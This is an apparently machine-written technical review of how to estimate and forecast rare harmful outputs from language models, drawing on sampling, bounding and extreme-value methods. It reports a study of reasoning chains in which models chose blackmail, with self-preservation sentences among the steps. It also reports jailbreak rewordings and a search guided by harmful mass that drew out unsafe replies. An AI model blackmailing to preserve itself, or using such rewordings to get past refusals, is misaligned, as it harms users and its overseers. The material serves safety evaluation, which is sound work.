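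A small margin can help locate possible forks, but it also flags many harmless choices. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that methods based on entropy often flag positions where the options mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Its own method generates several continuations from each option and checks whether the outcomes differ. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch, reports that 83% of its branches on one set of maths problems came during or just after a key reasoning step. Many of the tokens were variables, digits and operators, where a small change can alter a calculation.

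Changing one step may not remove an idea from a model's reasoning, because the model can return to it later. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing sentences from chains of reasoning, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. They took 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four models and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. When a removed idea reappeared, they resampled until it no longer appeared.

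Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Since every chain had ended in blackmail, the experiment shows which steps sustain a failure. To study near misses, researchers would need to start from chains that ended safely and find the steps where another choice would have led to blackmail.

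### The last margin after a chain of reasoning

On the question about the actress, GPT-3.5's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. As in the earlier experiment with replaced reasoning, the last token only repeats a conclusion that the text already contains.

A refusal that follows reasoning can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model's reasoning decides to refuse in 90% of runs and to comply in the other 10%. After deciding to refuse, it complies once in 100,000 times, and after deciding to comply, it does so 99.9% of the time. The total chance of compliance is

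0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 0.10

A single run will most likely end in a refusal with a behaviour margin of 11.5. You can't tell from that margin that a new run has a one-in-ten chance of complying.

Whether a model is likely to answer unsafely can depend on which reasoning chain it samples. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts designed to draw toxic text and ten coding prompts, then calculated bounds on the probability that the answer after each chain would be unsafe. An answer counted as risky if this probability was above 10%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, seven of the toxicity prompts and nine of the coding prompts led to risky answers after some chains and safe answers after others. For a Qwen3 reasoning model, this was true of five coding prompts and none of the toxicity prompts.

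Reading the chain helps, but it can miss a risk. When a model decided in its chain to refuse a toxic request, its answer was risky only 5.8% of the time for the first model and 3.0% for the second. On coding prompts, when the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the answer was risky 22% and 49% of the time, respectively. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, and the answer then added it.

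There may also be no single point where the model went wrong. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of each chain into a prompt without the hint. As the copied part grew, the model usually became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer, with no jump at any one sentence. A bias spread over dozens of small choices would be hard to see in the margin between the top two options at any one of them.

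*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) offers more direct evidence that models commit to a path, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Accuracy on exam questions fell sharply when researchers kept each answer up to a late position and resampled the rest. However, if the same model writes both parts with the same settings, the combined answers should be right as often as the originals on average. The fall probably reflects some other difference, such as the sampling settings.

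### Harmful reachability by hand

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define harmful reachability as the total probability of a prompt's harmful continuations within a set number of tokens:

H(x) = Σ p(y|x), summed over every continuation y of L tokens that a judge labels harmful

Here x is the prompt, L is the number of tokens, and p(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities along the continuation. We can add a second step to the three-token example at temperature 1, assuming for simplicity that two tokens are enough to determine whether the reply complies.

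| First token | Second token | Probability of both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (0.667) | "can't" (0.95) | 0.634 | Refuses |
| "I" (0.667) | "can" (0.05) | 0.033 | Complies |
| "Sorry" (0.300) | a comma (0.99) | 0.297 | Refuses |
| "Sorry" (0.300) | "for" (0.01), as in "Sorry for the delay, here it is" | 0.003 | Complies |
| "Sure" (0.033) | a comma (0.60) | 0.020 | Complies |
| "Sure" (0.033) | "but" (0.40), as in "Sure but I can't help" | 0.013 | Refuses |

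Harmful reachability is 0.033 + 0.003 + 0.020 = 0.056. This is higher than the probability of "Sure", even though 40% of the replies that open with "Sure" recover. The largest term, 0.033, comes from replies that open with "I", which greedy decoding picks and a first-token measure would count as a refusal.

Working backwards gives the same total. The chance of compliance is 0.05 after "I", 0.01 after "Sorry" and 0.60 after "Sure". The average of these, weighted by the probabilities of the three openings, is 0.056. This method is convenient for larger trees because it summarizes everything below a token in one number.

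### Bounded Continuation Analysis

A full tree is far too large to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two steps give 2.5 billion paths. But a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) found in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* that the three most probable tokens in a Gemma model had an average combined probability of 0.9. They built trees from only the most probable tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues adapted the approach to harmful replies, calling it Bounded Continuation Analysis.

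At each step, the analysis keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 0.99, but never more than two. It continues for eight tokens, producing a tree with at most 256 endings. Qwen2.5 7B, a language model, then classifies each ending as harmful or harmless, and the analysis adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Building the tree takes at most 255 runs of the network, about as many as writing two 128-token replies.

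The analysis assigns the probability of every dropped token to an "unknown" outcome. In the example above, it would keep "I" and "Sorry" and drop "Sure", because of the limit of two. After "Sorry", the comma alone reaches 0.99, so the analysis would also drop "for". It would find a harmful mass of 0.033 and an unknown mass of 0.036. The true harmful reachability must therefore lie between 0.033 and 0.069, and here it is 0.056.

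If the top two tokens always held at least 99% of the probability, the tree would keep at least 0.99^8, or 92%, of it after eight steps. But the two-token limit can leave out more than 1% at a step. If the top two tokens held 90% at every step, the tree would keep only 43% after eight steps. A low harmful mass is therefore reassuring only if the unknown mass is also low.

Eight tokens is also a short horizon. The judge has to predict where an unfinished reply is going, without the text that would show whether the reply recovers or a refusal turns into compliance. To check whether the measure still predicts complete replies, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 harmful requests, each in 18 reworded versions. They sampled 100 replies to each of the 540 prompts from four open models and used a different judge to count the harmful ones.

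The rank correlation between harmful mass and the share of harmful replies was 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 for Mistral 7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. For each request, choosing the rewording with the most harmful mass produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful replies as choosing one at random. This is good evidence that the first eight tokens are informative about the whole reply. It doesn't show that harmful mass on one prompt predicts failures on another, because the replies were sampled from the same prompts on which harmful mass was measured.

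Kapoor and colleagues also used harmful mass to guide an automated search for jailbreaks. On a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 8B, this search succeeded in 73.3% of runs, compared with 64.2% for a search guided by a judge of the finished replies. But when the search also used harmful mass to choose which candidate to return, the success rate fell to 31.7%. Counting a success from either search raised coverage to 81.7%. A harmful start is therefore a good reason to test a prompt further, but a judge still has to read the finished reply.

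### When rewording changes the order

The same four models refused all 100 plain harmful requests under greedy decoding, so they would have looked equally safe on an ordinary test. But their harmful mass differed by a factor of about 100. Kapoor and colleagues then remeasured harmful mass with 18 rewordings of each request and kept the highest value.

| Model | Harmful mass, plain requests | Harmful mass, worst rewording | Requests with any harmful sample when reworded |
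|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Mistral had about 50 times as much harmful mass as either Qwen model on plain requests, but less than both after rewording. A developer who picked Qwen over Mistral because Qwen's refusals looked more secure would have gained no protection against these rewordings. The plain results were more informative about Llama, which had the least harmful mass in both tests.

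The reversal is less certain than the disappearance of the gap. Up to 0.218 of Mistral's probability could lie in the unknown outcome, which is more than enough to put it level with Qwen. The last figures are also maximums, so a model vulnerable to one rewording can score as high as one vulnerable to all 18.

### A proven minimum

An incomplete tree of continuations can leave out harmful ones but can't add any, so the total probability of the harmful continuations in it is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this to prove a minimum probability of harm for a model on a given prompt. The bound holds however the search picks its branches, though a poor search makes it lower.

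They compare the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless replies to find a direction associated with harm. Their search then expands the branches that are both probable and well aligned with that direction. When a partial reply counts as harmful, the search adds its whole probability to the bound and stops exploring that branch. This is valid only if no later text can make the reply harmless again, so the method excludes recovery by definition.

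Limited to 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved that Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 4-in-10-million chance of a harmful reply to one request at temperature 1. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no harmful replies. At temperature 0.2, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. In another experiment, the search found an unusual token that was always among the ten most probable and led to harmful replies when sampled. Ordinary sampling would have needed an enormous number of replies to find that token.

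The bound can also be far below the true rate of harm. For a different request to Llama 3.1 8B, 8.6% of sampled replies were harmful, but the proven minimum was about 4 in a billion. A standard confidence interval from those samples gave a lower limit of 2.4%, with a small chance of being wrong. The search is therefore most useful when harm is very rare, and sampling is much better when harm is common.

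"Proven" also means proven relative to the judge, which in most of these experiments was a list of forbidden words. A refusal that mentioned one of those words would therefore count as harmful. Some harmful replies began much like refusals, stressing that the act was illegal before giving the information. Both the first-token gap and an eight-token tree could miss these replies.

### Why a useful maximum is harder

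An upper bound on the probability of harm has to count everything unexplored as possibly harmful. In the small tree above, the bound fell to 0.069 because the analysis had found that 93% of the probability led to refusals. The search by Nazeri and colleagues looks only for harmful replies and doesn't add up the probability of safe ones. Because it can't rule out that all the remaining probability leads to harm, it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

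Wadhwa and colleagues get both upper and lower bounds by counting complete safe replies as well as harmful ones. Their method always expands the most probable unfinished reply, and they proved that no other order resolves all replies above a given probability in fewer runs of the network. It works well for short, predictable answers. On prompts designed to make Qwen3 4B reveal email addresses in at most 16 tokens, it placed the average probability of a leak between 48.3% and 48.7% after 16 runs of the network per prompt.

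The bounds were much wider for replies of up to 32 tokens, placing the same model's average probability of toxic text between 9% and 32%. On coding prompts, a search that used about 6,100 runs per prompt still left 15% of the probability unresolved on average, which is far too much to rule out a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

Refusals are especially hard to cover because they can be worded in so many ways. If every token of a 50-token refusal has a probability of 0.9, that exact text has a probability of only 0.5%, so a search has to add up the probabilities of many similar texts to prove that refusing is likely. Of the 301 chains in which the Qwen3 reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request, Wadhwa and colleagues could prove for only one that the answer would be safe at least 90% of the time. For most of the others, they could prove neither that the answer was safe nor that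 it was risky.

Each of these bounds applies to one exact prompt. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random from 10,000 combinations of a privacy request and adversarial instructions. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the combinations had more than a 10% chance of producing a leaked address. This result gives no bound for attacks outside those 10,000 combinations.

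## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful output

Searching through unchosen continuations can prove that a harmful reply is possible, but the lower bound it gives on the probability of harm can be millions of times below the true value. The usual way to measure that probability is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. When harm is rare, most such tests find none, and that result needs careful interpretation.

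### What zero failures show

Suppose a tester samples n replies to a prompt and finds no harmful ones. If each reply independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean replies, U is about 0.03, so the test can't rule out a rate of one harmful reply in 34. After 10,000 clean replies, U is 0.0003. For n clean replies, U is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces discussion of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that zero observed events don't imply zero risk.

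A tester needs 2,995 trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates this number for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials.

The formula assumes that the tester chose n in advance and that the trials are independent. Sampling 100 replies to each of 30 prompts gives 3,000 replies, but not 3,000 independent tests of how the model handles new prompts. If one prompt in 50 always produces a harmful reply, a random set of 30 prompts will include none of these prompts 55% of the time.

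A clean test also leaves the lower limit at zero, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, so it can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 replies from one that never fails. The model's scores can help because they give a probability for every harmful reply, including those that don't appear in the sample.

### The same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output a test can miss when it samples only one reply per query. They gave five open chat models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 replies to each query at temperature 1. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

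| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A measure based on the token "I" would have counted one of Llama 3.1 8B's harmful replies as a refusal, because the reply began "I can provide you with general information".

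The safety ranking of the models changed with the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied under greedy decoding. With 100 samples per query on a subset of 100 queries, Llama gave a harmful reply to 11% of them and Qwen to 17%. Beyond about 1,000 samples per query, Llama had failed on more queries than Qwen.

Such a reversal can happen when one model has a few risky queries and another has many slightly risky ones. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of a harmful reply on a tenth of queries and no risk on the rest. Model B has the same 5% chance on a twentieth of queries, and a 0.05% chance on another 60%. After 100 samples per query, A has failed on about 10% of queries and B on 8%. After 10,000, A is still at 10% but B has reached 65%. Yet on average only 0.28% of B's replies are harmful, compared with 0.5% of A's. Counting queries with at least one failure therefore shows how widespread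 the risk is, but not how often users will get a harmful reply.

The judge's mistakes also matter more as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe queries will get at least one false flag in 10,000 samples. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was better than this, since even if all of Olmo's flagged queries were mistakes, the false flag rate would be only about one in 50,000. Such mistakes can't explain Llama's 74% unless the judge misread Llama's refusals far more often than Olmo's.

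### Sampling from a less safe version

Nearly all of those 10,000 replies are refusals, which add little to an estimate of harm. Importance sampling draws replies from a less safe version of the model, which often gives harmful ones, and corrects for the difference between the two versions.

Let p(y) be the probability of reply y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the less safe version. Let h(y) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of harm under the original model is

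P = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × h(y)

The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by q(y), so its value is the same. But it is now an average over replies drawn from the less safe version, which n samples can estimate:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(y) h(y), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

In the three-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.033. Suppose a less safe version raises that probability to 0.5. About 500 of 1,000 samples then open with "Sure", and each has a weight of 0.033/0.5 = 0.066. The estimated probability of "Sure" is 500 × 0.066/1,000, which equals the original 0.033.

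Each model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the reply's tokens. If a harmful reply has a log-probability of −60 under the original model and −51.5 under the less safe one, its weight is exp(−8.5), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If 500 of 1,000 samples from the less safe model are harmful, with that average weight, the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁴/1,000 = 10⁻⁴. Sampling 1,000 replies from the original model would produce no harmful replies about 90% of the time. Importance sampling uses the original model only to compute the probability of replies from the less safe one, so the original model never has to write a harmful reply.

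If every harmful reply had exactly the same weight, this estimate would have a standard error of about 3%, and ordinary sampling would need ten million replies to match it. Real weights vary a lot, so the reduction in samples is much smaller. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

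They also tested importance sampling on harmless but leading questions, 20 designed to draw flattering agreement and 20 designed to draw invented facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattering agreement, the rarer of the two behaviours.

The main comparison left out queries for which none of 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at much lower probabilities. For one query to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. Even the reference values are uncertain when harm is rare. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018.

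### How a poor choice spoils the estimate

Angell and colleagues made their less safe versions by adjusting the original model's internal activations by an amount they could vary. A stronger adjustment produces harmful replies more often, but they are less like the ones the original model would write. The estimate is still right on average as long as the less safe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but a single estimate can be badly wrong.

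Suppose that 499 of the 500 harmful replies have a weight of 10⁻⁶ and one has a weight of 0.1. The estimate is still about 10⁻⁴, but nearly all of it comes from one reply. A second run that missed that reply would give about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 200 times lower, and its weights would all be similar, so they would give no sign of the problem. Weights this uneven arise easily in long replies. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the less safe version does, the weight is about 17,000.

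The ideal sampling model would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal P, so a single sample would be enough to find P. Nobody can build this model directly, so Angell and colleagues used 10% of the queries to search for the settings that came closest to it. Their sampling models could mix in the original model's probabilities at each token, which keeps every reply possible. They could also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, each token has the same probability under both models, so the rest of the reply doesn't change the weight. For each model tested, the tuned settings gave a lower error than the alternatives.

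A judge's false alarms can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the example with an estimate of 10⁻⁴, half of the samples are refusals, and their average weight is about 2 because the original model refuses almost every time. Mistaking one refusal for a harmful reply would typically add about 2/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 21 times too high. Users of the method should therefore read the few replies that contribute most to the estimate.

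### An independent test

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares importance sampling with Weighted Ensemble, a method that doesn't need a less safe version of the model. Weighted Ensemble starts many replies from the original model and pauses every few tokens to sort them into groups. It then copies partial replies in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping the total weight of each group the same.

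Suppose there are 100 partial replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them seem more likely to end in harm. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two, splitting their combined weight of 0.02 so that each copy gets 0.0004. If five of these copies end in harm and no other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping wastes computation. In one test with random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

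Liu and colleagues gave each method 1,024 samples for harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the test five times. The table shows how far each method's average was from a reference value based on 10,000 ordinary samples. The last column shows the typical error the standard formula predicts for ordinary sampling with the same number of samples.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble | Ordinary sampling, expected |
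|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Weighted Ensemble beat importance sampling but was no better than we'd expect from ordinary sampling, which isn't surprising when harm is this common. The comparison is also weak evidence against Angell and colleagues' method, because these runs mostly show what happens when the sampling model is poorly chosen. On disinformation, only 2.3% of the sampling model's replies were harmful, slightly fewer than the original model's, and a sampling model that produces no more harm than the original can't reduce the number of samples needed.

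A test with rarer harm used a tiny model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about one story in 80,000 was toxic. Importance sampling had an error of 35%, and the better versions of Weighted Ensemble had errors between 1% and 4%. These errors were measured against a reference value from about a million stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so the reference itself has a standard error of about 28%. The difference between 1% and 35% is therefore weaker evidence for Weighted Ensemble than it appears. Liu and colleagues calculate that the best versions needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

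Their clearest result came from broadening the definition of harm. They lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt and reused the samples they had already drawn. The error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%, while most versions of Weighted Ensemble stayed within 4%. A sampling model tuned to produce one kind of harm rarely produces the kinds that a broader definition adds. A developer who expects the definition to change would do better to keep samples from the original model or draw new ones.

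### Extrapolating between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also uses a less safe version but doesn't reweight its replies. It blends the two models' logits at every token:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The method measures how often several blends comply, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate using only blends that comply less than 50% of the time, and extends the line to α = 1.

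A single choice between refusing and complying shows why a straight line is plausible. Suppose refusal leads by 9 in the original model and trails by 3 in the less safe one. The blended margin is then 12α − 3, which is 3 at α = 0.5 and 6 at α = 0.75. These margins give compliance rates of 4.7% and 0.25%. Extending the line through these two points predicts 0.013% for the original model (α = 1), close to the true 0.012%. For whole replies, which involve many choices, the straight line is only an observed pattern.

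The developers tested the method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They tried to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 replies. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

The factor of 30 isn't comparable with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report, because it comes from AUROC, which measures only how well the estimates rank the requests. Estimates that are all ten times too low can still rank them perfectly. The comparison that produced the factor of 30 also used a basic version of importance sampling, which drew every token from the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to matter.

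A more serious objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. One critic gave the example of a model that might insult its user. The less safe version often outputs "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". The original outputs "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Blending in the less safe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the line gives an estimate of one in a million, while the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

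The same example would cause trouble for importance sampling, because "buffoon" would have an enormous weight but would almost never appear in the sample, as in the case where one reply supplied nearly the whole estimate. The critic suggested limiting how far the blend can raise any token's probability above its value in a trusted model. With a limit of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 could rise to at most 0.002. This stops one favoured wording from crowding out the others, though the probability of a 100-token reply could still rise by a factor of up to 2^100. The critic also doubted that training the less safe version to cover more kinds of failure would be enough, because that version could still raise the logit of one wording without limit.

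### Rare inputs instead of rare replies

The methods above fix the prompt and let the reply vary. Wu and Hilton's study from the first section instead varies the input, estimating how often a chosen token is the greedy choice on random inputs. An input counts as a zero whether that token trails the top one by 0.05 or by 20.

The margin still helps with the estimate because near misses show how the scores are spread. Suppose the token being studied never wins in 65,000 random inputs, but its margin over the highest-scoring other token averages −8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. To win, it would need a margin five standard deviations above average. If the margins follow a bell curve, that happens about three times in ten million. The weakness is that the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with no observations.

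Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates the probability with less reliance on a fixed curve. It takes the network's last internal activations for a set of random inputs and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 65,000 inputs give more than four billion pairings. The estimate is the share of pairings in which the target token ranks first. This assumes that the two parts are independent, so that a part from one input could have occurred with the remainder from another.

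Wu and Hilton's other methods apply importance sampling to the input. These methods shift the random text towards tokens that raise the chosen token's logit, then reweight each input according to its original probability. They were the most accurate in the comparison, but they require the exact probability of each input, which nobody has for real users' prompts.

### How to score an estimate of zero

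Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these input searches often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they never find an input that works. That makes them hard to compare with other methods. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = true/estimate − log(true/estimate) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a new model wouldn't have those probabilities.

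Parulekar and Liu's replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, adds up the error over every probability s between the true probability and the estimate, giving each s a weight of (s + ε)^(−α). The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The setting α, which is unrelated to the blending above, controls which kind of error the loss penalizes more. The table shows the loss when ε is negligible, scaled so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

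| Setting | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

For any α, the best strategy is to report the true probability, so the loss doesn't reward deliberate exaggeration.

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that uses near misses to reach the rare output in stages. It starts with a large set of internal activations and measures the target token's margin over its best competitor in each. It keeps the activations with the largest margins, those above a cutoff, then copies them and varies the copies slightly without letting their margins fall below that cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats the process until the margin reaches zero. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six cutoffs, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

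On the same small models that Wu and Hilton used, the best method depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, the new estimator beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. With α = 2, which penalizes overestimates lightly, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake when a developer is deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough. The new estimator is less biased and could be better for choosing which of hundreds of possible failures to investigate first, though its errors vary more from token to token.

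The new estimator replaces one assumption with another, that activations follow a heavy-tailed curve. It fits this curve to real activations and uses it to vary them. Where the curve fits badly, as it did for hexadecimal text, some estimates are far too low. The estimator can also generate activations that no actual text would produce.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. At a probability of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's four billion random inputs contain only about four successes, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu note that the methods' own errors are much larger. A bigger problem is that the benchmark differs from ordinary use. Its inputs are strings of independently chosen tokens, and its "failures" are arbitrary single tokens.

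## Forecasting deployment failures from the worst near misses

A developer can estimate the probability of harm for each of 1,000 test queries, but users may later send billions. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst of those queries will be. They measure these elicitation probabilities on a small test set, find the trend among the ten highest, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The forecast needs no failures in the test set, so it is the most direct attempt to predict failures from near misses.

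### Why the worst queries matter most

Suppose a deployed model receives a million queries. For 999,000 of them, the elicitation probability is one in a billion, and for the other 1,000 it is one in 1,000. If the model answers each query once, the large group should produce about 0.001 failures and the small group about one, so nearly all of the risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries.

A test set of 1,000 random queries would contain about one of these risky queries, and an ordinary test that sampled a single reply to it would almost certainly find nothing harmful. Measuring the query's elicitation probability would show that it is a near miss.

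Risk can also be spread thinly. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no query is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
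- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

All three depend on how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

### Extending a line through the ten worst queries

The average of many independent draws tends to follow a bell curve. Similarly, extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many draws approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that their data belong to the Gumbel family, in which each equal step up in score makes scores that high rarer by the same factor.

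They apply this to a transformed probability, the elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is a query's elicitation probability and the logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and can take any value, so a straight line can continue upwards without producing a probability above 1. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ, the Gumbel assumption implies that, among the highest scores,

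log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000, the highest counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second as a one-in-500 score, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

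The pattern is easiest to see in −log p, which shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the line continues as follows:

| Number of queries | −log p of the worst query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Measured |
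| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The forecast implies that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a failure about once in 60 replies. A developer who saw only the measured rows might think the model was safe.

The example also shows how sensitive the method is to a few measurements. If the one-in-1,000 query had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall more than fiftyfold, from 0.017 to 0.0003. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between test sets still affect their forecasts.

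Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee a straight line for language models. It describes a limit, which a set of 1,000 queries may not have reached, and it allows two other families of distributions. Jones and colleagues support their choice with an analogy to training. As developers use more computation, the logarithm of a model's average prediction loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Like training, picking the worst of n queries is a kind of search, so a similar line is plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it holds.

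### Forecasts of misuse

The first experiments covered 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a version of Claude without safety training wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, then randomly split the rest into small test sets and large "deployment" sets.

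In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which a single run of the network can calculate. In the behaviour-frequency experiments, p was the probability of the key word given the start of that sentence. The log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so typical queries influence its forecasts as much as the worst ones do.

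The table shows the factor by which each method's forecasts were typically too high or too low. Jones and colleagues report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

| Quantity | Line through the ten worst | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The baseline's forecast was too low 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may release a model based on a forecast that is too low.

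Most of these errors would make no difference to a decision, even though the typical error was a factor of 47, because the probability of one exact sentence was usually tiny. The forecasts were better with larger test sets. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the typical error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000.

The baseline's huge error on behaviour frequency shows why the shape of the tail matters. Behaviour frequency measures how many queries it takes to reach a given level of risk. If the tail rises slowly, a modest underestimate of the risk at each level becomes a huge underestimate of how often queries cross the threshold.

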